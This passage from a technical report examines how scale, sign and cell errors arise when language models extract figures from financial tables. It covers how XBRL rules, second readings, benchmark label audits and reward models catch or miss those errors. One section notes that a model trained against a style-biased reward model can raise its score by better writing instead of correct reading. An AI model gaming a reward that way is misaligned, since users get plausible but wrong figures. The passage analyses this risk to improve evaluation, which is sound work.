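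Year-on-year comparisons are much worse at finding sign mistakes. The invented company's operating income fell from 4,200 to −1,400. A model that drops the parentheses around the negative figure reports a smaller fall, to 1,400, so a program that flags large changes would be more likely to flag the correct figure than the wrong one.

The table below summarizes the checks. Its entries apply when the model has extracted the whole source table, the figures used for comparison are right, and a second reading doesn't repeat the first one's mistake.

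**Which checks can detect each mistake**

| Mistake | Column sums | Links between statements | Last year's report | Plausible range | Second independent reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scale for the whole table | No | Only if the other statement is right | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Wrong scale in one row | Yes, if part of a sum | For linked figures | Yes | Often | Yes |
| One flipped sign | Yes, if part of a sum | For linked figures | Rarely | For some items | Yes |
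| Two whole columns swapped | No | Often | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| One figure from the wrong column | Yes, if part of a sum | For linked figures | Often | Rarely | Yes |
| Wrong-cell match | No | No | No | No | Only if it records the cell |
| Missing footnote | No | No | If the company restated the figure | No | Only if it includes the notes |

### Rules for official filings

XBRL US has used checks like these on company filings for years. An annual report can have too many figures to check by hand. One from Pfizer had 3,622 tagged facts, according to XBRL US (2019). The organization's Data Quality Committee, which includes investors, data companies and filing agents, writes rules that companies can run before they file. The rules are free, and the current version listed by XBRL US dates from June 2026.

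One rule checks that a company's assets equal its liabilities plus equity. The equation still balances if every figure has the same wrong scale, just as the sums in the invented table still add up.

XBRL US's *Negative Values* (2015) lists items that shouldn't be negative and reports an error if one of them is. SEC staff (2011) had found companies that entered revenue and shares issued as negative. A rule of this kind can catch both mistakes, but not a net loss stored as a profit.

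Even the listed items need exceptions. A presentation on the website of the IFRS Foundation, which oversees international accounting standards, includes code with several conditions that make the sign rule skip certain figures. One condition seems to cover eliminations, which remove sales between a company's own divisions and can make revenue legitimately negative.

The committee has several rules for scale, which mostly rely on the expected size of a figure. XBRL US's *Balance Sheet Numerical Scaling* (2024) applies to larger listed companies and reports an error if no value on the balance sheet exceeds 1,000,000. This catches a company that reports in millions and stores its $5 billion in assets as $5,000. If the company mistakenly treats the figure as thousands, it stores $5 million, which passes. The rule also can't catch figures that are too large.

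XBRL US's *Invalid Value for Percentage Items* (2020) has a similar gap. XBRL stores 11% as 0.11, so the rule flags most percentage items with a value above 10. It would catch 11% stored as 11, but not the invented company's revenue growth of 5.1% stored as 5.1.

Other rules compare two figures. XBRL US's *Scale* (2020) reports an error if the share count on the cover and the one on the balance sheet differ by a factor of more than 100, so it catches three extra zeros but not a single extra zero. XBRL US's *Dimensional Values Larger than the Default* (2022) flags parts that exceed their total, such as a division with more revenue than the whole company, but it misses a part that is a thousand times too small.

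A newer XBRL US rule checks whether the public float falls within a plausible range, with 500 as its example of a value to flag. It should also catch the $78 that one company reported instead of $78 million. It probably wouldn't catch the company that reported $8 billion instead of $800 million, because many large companies do have a float of $8 billion.

These gaps are partly deliberate, because the committee tries to avoid false alarms and tighter limits would flag more correct figures. A company that keeps getting false warnings may start to ignore them all.

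XBRL US says the sign rules reduced errors. The number of filings with wrong negative values rose in 2014 and early 2015, then began to fall in the third quarter of 2015, when the committee published its first draft rules. The number rose again in early 2017, when new rules detected previously uncounted errors, but by the end of that year it was lower than a year earlier. It changed little from the third quarter of 2018 onward.

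The timing suggests that the rules helped, but XBRL US sponsors them and had no comparison group of companies without access to them. Companies were also gaining experience with XBRL, which would have reduced errors anyway. The leveling off may mean that the remaining errors come from companies that don't use the rules or don't act on the warnings. Romanek's *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks*, a list on a law firm's website, still ranks wrong signs third and wrong scales seventh, but it doesn't include counts.

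### What simple checks missed in a materials database

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026), a materials science study, gives clearer figures for what such checks catch. It used GPT-4o to collect measurements of electro-optic materials, which bend light differently under an applied voltage. Each measurement needs the right unit, material, conditions and label for its direction in the crystal, and as in a financial table, these can be wrong even when the number is right.

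The model extracted 816 values from 43 papers, and an automatic filter accepted 414 of them. The team compared 112 of the accepted values, from three papers, with values collected by hand. Thirty of the 112 (27%) were defective. The three papers were old and full of dense tables, so the rate is probably lower for typical modern papers.

Manoj and colleagues then applied simple checks that don't require the correct answers. One tested whether a crystal of that type could have the reported property at all. Another compared the stored number with the text it came from, and found values that were wrong by a factor of 100. Together, the checks flagged 29 values, including 21 of the 30 defective ones.

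Seven of the nine missed errors paired the right number with a wrong label that was still possible for the crystal. This is similar to taking a figure from the wrong row of a financial table. The other two had the wrong unit, and the extracted data lacked the related values needed to detect the mistake.

The comparison with the source text would be easy to adapt to financial tables. A program could store "(1,400)" and "in thousands" beside the value −1,400,000 and check that they agree. This would catch conversion mistakes, but not parentheses lost before the program stored the text.

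The team also tested equations that connect different properties of a crystal, much as sums connect the rows of an income statement. It planted ten errors, one at a time, in two sets of published measurements, and the equations caught eight, including a lost minus sign. The pattern of failed equations helped identify the wrong value.

The two misses were a 10% copying error and a number from the neighboring table cell. Both effects were small compared with the measurement uncertainty. Financial sums are exact apart from rounding, so checking them would catch both mistakes in any figure large enough for the error to exceed the rounding.

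### Catch rates by type of error

Manoj and colleagues also generated artificial data sets in which they knew every error, because real papers don't come with a list of their errors. Each set had about 1,300 records on 400 materials, and 15% of the records were wrong. The team combined four kinds of checks: plausible ranges, equations, agreement between reports of the same value, and a model that predicted values from similar materials.

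Together, they caught 81% of the errors, and 85% of the records they flagged were really wrong.

**Errors caught in the artificial data, by type**

| Type of error | Caught |
|---|---:|
| Wrong unit or scale | 100% |
| Value with the label of another property, or with lost conditions | 96–98% |
| Wrong value copied into several reports | 78% |
| Invented value | 68% |
| Misread digit or decimal point | 57% |
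| Value from another material, often a similar one | 55% |

Scale errors were the easiest to catch because the program had something to compare them with, and a factor of 1,000 is hard to miss. Checking values against plausible ranges alone caught only 38% of them. The hardest errors to catch were those that produced believable values, such as a number from a similar material.

The high detection rate for wrong labels doesn't match the check of real papers, where seven of 11 correct numbers with wrong labels went undetected. The artificial errors may have been more obvious than the real ones. Manoj and colleagues warn that the percentages depend on how they designed the data and don't predict results for a real database. The order of the error types is more informative than the exact rates.

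Comparing reports also couldn't identify errors in materials with only one or two reports, because there is no majority between two different values. It worked best for materials with more than ten reports, where it caught 86% of errors. A figure in a company's accounts may appear in several documents, but the same company usually produces all of them.

False alarms make up a larger share of warnings when errors are rare. When 5% of the records were wrong instead of 15%, only 55% of the flagged records were actually wrong. With an error rate like the 3.6% in Nandula's test of Qwen3.5-9B, a checker who follows up every warning could spend much of their time on correct figures.

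Warnings can help people decide which records to check first. In one test, ranking the records by how suspicious they seemed put 83% of the errors in the top 15%. Checking the same number of records at random would have found 15% of them. The data had a 15% error rate, and ranking would probably be less efficient with fewer errors to find.

### When two readings fail together

A second reading can catch mistakes that pass every sum check, which is why double entry works so well for typing. Models make a second reading easy, but two models are more likely than two typists to make the same mistake.

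Suppose each model gets a share p of the figures wrong. For a share s of all figures, both give the same wrong answer because of a shared cause, such as a missing scale line. When they make separate mistakes on the same figure, the chance that their answers still match is q. The share of mistakes that a comparison misses is then roughly

$$\text{missed} \approx s + q\,(p - s)^2$$

If p is 5%, each model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 figures. If the models' mistakes had no shared causes, comparing their answers would miss at most two or three. If s is 2%, the comparison would miss about 20, almost all from shared causes. Making each model slightly more accurate would barely help unless it also reduced the shared mistakes.

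When two models both misread a value, the chance that they give the same wrong answer depends on the kind of mistake. A five-digit number such as 55,100 can have one wrong digit in about 45 ways, so two separate misreadings will rarely match. A sign can be wrong in only one way, so two models that both get it wrong always agree. Scale is similar, because a model that misreads thousands will usually choose millions or no scale at all. Agreement between two models is therefore stronger evidence for the digits than for the sign or scale.

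A shared cause at any step can lead two models to the same mistake. Both may receive the same stored text, as in *ORCHID*, where some minus signs were already missing. They may receive the same cropped image without the caption, or misread the same confusing header. Two versions of one model probably share more mistakes than models from different companies. A model that is given the first answer before it checks the page doesn't provide an independent reading.

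Manoj and colleagues describe a similar problem with published data. If several papers copy a wrong value from an earlier one, a majority vote can select it over the correct value. They recommend storing the number of independent sources with each value. In finance, two data providers that use the same company's XBRL filing count as one source.

Users can make two readings more independent by giving one model the full page as an image and another the full page as stored text. They could also ask one model for the figure and the other for the table's scale, column order and treatment of negative numbers. A program could then combine the second model's answers with the printed digits and compare the result with the first model's figure.

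The effect of a second reading also depends on how the program uses it. When Manoj and colleagues added a reading of the page images to an earlier version of their system, it found 43% of the correct values instead of 37%, but the share of extracted values that were correct fell from 46% to 38%. The extra reading seems to have added values instead of confirming existing ones, which brought in new mistakes. A program that accepts a value only when both readings agree would let through fewer wrong values but leave more figures for a person to check.

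## What happens when missed mistakes become training labels

When a checker accepts a wrong figure, someone may later use it as a gold answer in a benchmark or as training data. The benchmark then penalizes models that read the table correctly, and a model trained on the figure can learn to repeat the mistake.

### Mistakes in benchmark answers

TAT-QA's annotators wrote out the calculation for each answer that required one, and researchers use software to convert these derivations into training labels. The supplement to *Enhancing Financial Table and Text Question Answering* (2022) counts the cases where this conversion went wrong. The team looked for derivations that its program couldn't use to reproduce the annotated answer, traced the failures to errors in the automatic labeling, and corrected what it could by hand.

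**Labeling errors in TAT-QA, in percent of questions of each type**

| Calculation | Share of training set | Training set, before | Training set, after | Development set, before | Development set, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sum | 2.3 | 11.6 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Average | 6.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Multiplication | 0.2 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Division | 3.7 | 12.0 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
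| Difference | 16.0 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Percentage change | 9.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 9.7 | 0.0 |

Across the six types, the error rate fell from about 5.3% to 1.8% in the training set and from 7.4% to 1.4% in the development set. Multiplication has the highest error rates, but so few questions use it that one or two labels can change them noticeably. Most of the remaining errors involve operations, such as comparisons, that neither TagOp nor the team's own model can perform.

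These errors are in labels made from the derivations, so the gold answers themselves may be right. A model trained on the labels still learns the errors. The counts also don't separate scale and sign errors from others.

*FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E et al., 2025) checked the gold answers to 1,330 questions from four datasets, including CodeFinQA and CodeTAT-QA, versions of FinQA and TAT-QA whose solutions are short programs. Two graduate students examined each question, and two chartered financial analysts settled disagreements. The team corrected 95 answers (7.1%) and clarified another 113 questions.

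**Revisions by Tang and colleagues, and accuracy of two DeepSeek models in percent**

| Dataset | Questions | Answers corrected | Questions clarified | DeepSeek-V3, before and after | DeepSeek-R1, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CodeFinQA | 795 | 55 | 58 | 61.76 → 85.41 | 60.88 → 87.42 |
| CodeTAT-QA | 288 | 19 | 9 | 89.24 → 91.67 | 89.58 → 93.75 |
| FinCode | 47 | 6 | 1 | 80.85 → 87.72 | 82.98 → 95.74 |
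| FinanceMath | 200 | 15 | 45 | 58.50 → 59.50 | 71.00 → 83.50 |

Every score rose, even though the team also made the marking stricter. FinanceMath's old rule ignored units and signs, so it treated 0.548, 548 and −548 as the same answer to one question about a percentage return. An appendix to *FinanceReasoning* gives another example, in which a lenient rule treated 0.01, 10 and 1% as equivalent. The new rule checks units, percentage formats and signs, and allows an error of only 0.2%.

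The team changed 14.2% of the questions or answers in CodeFinQA, but DeepSeek-V3's score rose 23.7 points and DeepSeek-R1's rose 26.5. At least 9 points of V3's gain and 12 of R1's must therefore have come from something other than the corrections, most likely clearer instructions about units and formats. If so, the original benchmark had marked many answers wrong because the instructions didn't specify whether to write a percentage as 0.051 or 5.1.

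The revision also changed which model scored higher. DeepSeek-V3 led by 0.9 points on the original CodeFinQA but trailed by 2.0 points on the revised version. A developer choosing between the two models by their original scores would have picked the one that did worse on the corrected questions.

Some of the faults resemble the mistakes that models make. One question asked what portion of a company's capital lease payments was due in 2018, but the table had no figures for 2018, so the team changed the year to 2008. Another asked for the "change" in cost of revenue, but its gold answer, 17.45, was the percentage change.

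Other checks of FinQA are less systematic, and none of the three below counts unit or sign mistakes separately. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviewed 100 answers that didn't match the gold answer and attributed 7% to a wrong gold answer or a faulty question. It classed most of the others as logical errors by the model. In one of those, the model gave a signed difference where the gold answer was the absolute difference, so the share of debatable gold answers may be higher than 7%.

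*T²-RAGBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses FinQA, found that some of FinQA's formulas didn't give the stated answers, and recalculated the answers from the formulas. This makes the answers match the formulas, but it can't fix a formula that uses the wrong year's figure.

Aiera, a company that uses language models to analyze transcripts and documents, checked FinQA answers by hand and published 91 verified questions. It found several wrong calculations, as well as questions that used "portion" or "ratio" when the answer was a decimal proportion. Aiera made a similar mistake in its own explanation, where it described 30 green balls out of 100 as a proportion of 0.3, or 3%, instead of 30%.

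### One release with two sets of answers

The clearest unit mistakes are in FinanceBench, a benchmark of questions about company filings. Its public release has 150 questions and gives the gold answers in both a dataset file and a set of results files. Tesseract Academy's audit, *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (July 2026), was able to compare the two versions as numbers for 51 questions. They differed for 15, always by a factor of exactly 100. All 15 questions ask for a percentage, and an answer such as 1.9% in the dataset file appears as 0.019 in the results files.

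Both versions are correct if the reader knows which convention applies. But a program that removes percent signs before comparing answers with the results files marks "1.9%" wrong and "0.019%" right. A model trained on those scores would learn to give percentages that are a hundred times too small. The audit also found that 4 of 16 percentage questions had a ratio below 1 as their gold answer.

The release also includes human judgments of 2,400 model answers as correct, incorrect or a refusal. Tesseract Academy points out that these judgments could be used to train a system that verifies answers. But an answer could count as correct if its overall conclusion was right, even if its figure was wrong. For the invented company, an answer that operating costs rose by 71.5% could pass because costs did rise. A verifier trained on such labels would learn to accept wrong figures when the conclusion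 is right.

Wherever the audit could locate the evidence in a filing, the page number in FinanceBench's evidence label was one too low, counting the first page as page 1. A developer who missed this would train a model to cite the page before the right one.

### Finding bad labels through disagreement

An efficient way to find wrong gold answers is to look at questions where models disagree with them. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, did this for Financial Touchstone, a benchmark with 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports. Several models answered the questions, and people reviewed every answer that an automatic judge had marked wrong. The review led to changes in 67 incomplete gold answers and 15 that contained claims the report didn't support.

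The original annotators had worked full-time for several weeks, without time pressure and with instructions to check every answer twice. They still confused figures for one division with figures for the whole company. When they searched a PDF for a keyword, they sometimes found half a table and missed its header or a footnote on the previous page.

Like any second reading, this method misses mistakes that the models and the annotator share. The automatic judge also tolerated differences in units, so some unit mistakes may never have reached a reviewer. The 82 corrections (2.8% of the questions) therefore probably undercount the mistakes.

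Reviewing every question before release is more thorough but takes far more work. *FinMMDocR* (2025), a benchmark built on financial documents with text, tables and charts, discarded 159 of 759 draft questions and revised 494 of the remaining 600. In 451 cases, the revision corrected or completed the evidence so that each number pointed to its exact source. In 80 cases, it fixed errors in the solution code, such as a wrong formula or a misassigned variable.

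### How much checking improves the labels

Suppose a fraction p of a model's answers contains a certain mistake, and checkers catch a fraction d of those answers. If they accept every correct answer, the share of accepted answers with the mistake is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

If 5% of answers contain the mistake (p) and checkers catch 30% of those (d), a batch of 1,000 answers has 50 with the mistake. The checkers catch 15 and accept the other 985, of which 35 are wrong. The error rate falls only from 5% to about 3.6%. The 30% is assumed, not measured.

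Checkers also reject some correct answers. If they do this with a fraction f, the share becomes

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

The error rate among accepted answers is 4.4% when f = 20%. It rises to 5% when f = 30%, which is the same as before anyone checked. Checking improves the data only if people reject wrong answers more often than right ones, and they may not when the mistake is hard to see.

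Checking also changes the mix of mistakes. Suppose the 50 wrong answers consist of 30 misread digits and 20 mistakes of scale, sign or column. If checkers catch 90% of the misread digits and 10% of the others, 3 misread digits and 18 other mistakes remain. Scale, sign and column mistakes then make up 86% of the errors, up from 40%, although the total has fallen from 50 to 21.

The mistakes that checkers miss may do harm out of proportion to their number. Misread digits are fairly random, so a model learns little from them. But if hundreds of training examples ignore the parentheses that mark negative numbers, a model can easily learn to ignore them too.

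### When style decides the comparison

Training a reward model on comparisons adds another problem, because a rater who misses the mistake still has to choose an answer. In the earlier example of the invented company's operating income, that rater may prefer the answer that reports a profit because it reads better.

If the rater notices the mistake with probability d, and otherwise picks the better-written answer with probability s, the correct but plainer answer wins with probability

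$$d + (1-d)(1-s)$$

With d = 30% and s = 80%, the right answer wins 44% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these choices scores the wrong answer 0.24 points higher than the right one.

In a large dataset, the correct answer will often be the better-written one, so choosing by style won't always select the mistake. But with d = 30%, style still determines the outcome of 70% of these comparisons. A model trained to maximize the reward model's score can then raise that score by writing better sentences, which is probably easier than learning to read signs reliably.

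Agreement between raters may not reveal missed mistakes. Suppose the better-written of two answers contains a mistake, and two raters each notice it 30% of the time, independently, and choose that answer whenever they miss it. They agree on 58% of the comparisons, and 84% of those agreements favor the wrong answer. If they notice the mistake only 10% of the time, they look more reliable because their agreement rises to 82%, but almost all of it favors the wrong answer.

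A preference dataset for models that read images could avoid turning missed mistakes into training labels by including pairs with a known answer. A program can create the wrong answer in each pair by changing only the sign, scale or year of a verified one. The share of raters who choose the original measures how often raters notice that kind of mistake, which an overall agreement rate cannot do.

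### Scoping errors in FinQA

Smink's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning* (2026), tested whether a reward model can learn to detect numbers with the wrong context. A scoping error attaches a correct number to the wrong entity, period, unit or condition. Smink also counts as scoping errors numbers that a model combines despite incompatible contexts, such as half-year and full-year figures, and specific numbers that it supplies from memory without evidence.

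In one FinQA example, the model gave the balance at the end of 2014 as $1,701 million instead of $1,171 million. The number 1,701 appeared in the table twice, as the balance at the end of 2013 and at the start of 2014, so a checker searching for it could have found it in either place.

Smink studied reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out an answer. The main model was a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters. For comparison, the model also checked numerical claims from news and politics against written evidence.

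**Errors found by people in the reasoning traces**

| | FinQA | Fact-checking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Traces reviewed | 41 | 38 |
| With a scoping error | 11 (26.8%) | 17 (44.7%) |
| Scoping errors that contributed to a wrong answer | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 6 of 17 (35.3%) |
| With an arithmetic error | 10 (24.4%) | 2 (5.3%) |

On FinQA, scoping errors were about as common as arithmetic errors and more often led to a wrong answer. Only 1 of the 26 traces with a correct answer had a scoping error, compared with 10 of the 15 with a wrong answer. The sample is small, so finding scoping errors in 11 of 41 traces is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 42%.

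The judgments were also difficult. One person reviewed all 79 traces, and a second reviewed about half. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.312, compared with 0.88 for the annotators of *FinCriticalED*, who had the easier task of marking facts on a page. The two reviewers then resolved their disagreements.

### An automatic detector

Smink first gave a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, the right answers and used it to judge whole traces. The model found only 3 of the 11 scoping errors in the FinQA sample. On the full test set, it reported scoping errors in 33% of traces with a wrong answer and 1% of those with a right answer. It seems to have checked for errors mainly when a trace's answer differed from the right one.

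The main detector works without access to the right answer. It first lists the numbers in the trace and matches them with those in the question and document. Qwen2.5-14B then classifies each unmatched number as either calculated by the model or supplied from its memory. Qwen also checks whether the trace uses each number in the right context and estimates how much each one matters to the answer. The detector flags a trace if a number used in the wrong context has at least half the weight it would have if all the numbers mattered equally.

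The detector found the numbers almost perfectly, at 99.4%, but judged the context correctly for only 76.8% of them. Its overall agreement with people on FinQA was 64.7 on weighted F1, which combines the scores for traces with and without errors. Smink calls this moderate, which seems generous because a detector that never flagged anything would have scored about 62 on the same 41 traces.

On the full FinQA test set, the detector flagged 22% of traces with a correct answer and 27% of those with a wrong one. Human checkers had found a much larger difference, 4% and 67%. The detector also flagged 48% of traces that never produced a usable answer, many of which repeated text until they reached the length limit. The flags therefore partly reflect general problems in the reasoning.

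### Reward models for correctness and scope

Smink then trained three small reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B. The first learned to predict whether an answer was correct, the second whether the detector would flag its trace, and the third both. The detector had flagged 2,512 of the 10,829 traces in the FinQA training data.

All three models were given the question, the trace and the answer, but not the document. They therefore needed little compute, and on FinQA the scoping model was about 290 times faster than the detector. But without the table, a reward model can't check whether 1,701 is the balance for 2013 or 2014. It can only detect signs of an error in the trace itself. The scoping model's judgments matched people's on 78.0% of the 41 FinQA traces, only two more than a rule that never reports an error.

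To test the reward models, Smink had a model answer each FinQA question 20 times and used different methods to choose one answer.

**FinQA accuracy by method of choosing among 20 answers, in percent**

| Method | Answers from DeepSeek's Qwen-based model | Answers from DeepSeek's Llama-based model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most common answer | 68.53 | 65.81 |
| Highest correctness score | 69.24 | 66.61 |
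| Detector removes flagged traces, then highest correctness score | 69.81 | 67.70 |
| Scoping model removes traces, then highest correctness score | 72.96 | 71.11 |
| Combined model does both steps | 74.20 | 73.06 |
| Combined model adds both scores together | 68.71 | 66.70 |
| Perfect choice | 83.51 | 83.30 |

The detector improved on the correctness score by only 0.6 and 1.1 points. The best method gained 5.0 and 6.4 points. Leaving out questions with no usable answer could explain some of that gain but not all of it, since at most 2.1% were excluded.

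Oddly, reward models trained to imitate the detector helped more than the detector itself, even though they couldn't see the table. They may have learned to recognize confused or repetitive reasoning, which often goes with a wrong answer. The gains are real but weak evidence that the models learned to detect a wrong year or unit.

Fact-checking results were less encouraging. When the evidence came from a search, removing the traces the detector had flagged lowered the correctness method's score from 55.5 to 52.7 for the Qwen-based model. Smink concludes that scoping signals bring modest, inconsistent gains and work best alongside a correctness signal.

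A reward model trained only on correctness penalized scoping errors slightly. On FinQA, it scored traces that a detector had flagged for these errors 0.030 to 0.058 lower than other traces, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was statistically significant but small, so a flagged trace could easily outscore a sound one. Because many of the flags were wrong, the difference for genuine scoping errors may be larger.

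Smink's scoring rule can also label wrong answers "correct". It removes currency and percent signs and compares absolute values, so it treats −1,400 and 1,400 as the same answer. If the invented company's operating loss were in the training data, the rule would label an answer reporting a profit of the same size "correct", as would a person who missed the parentheses.
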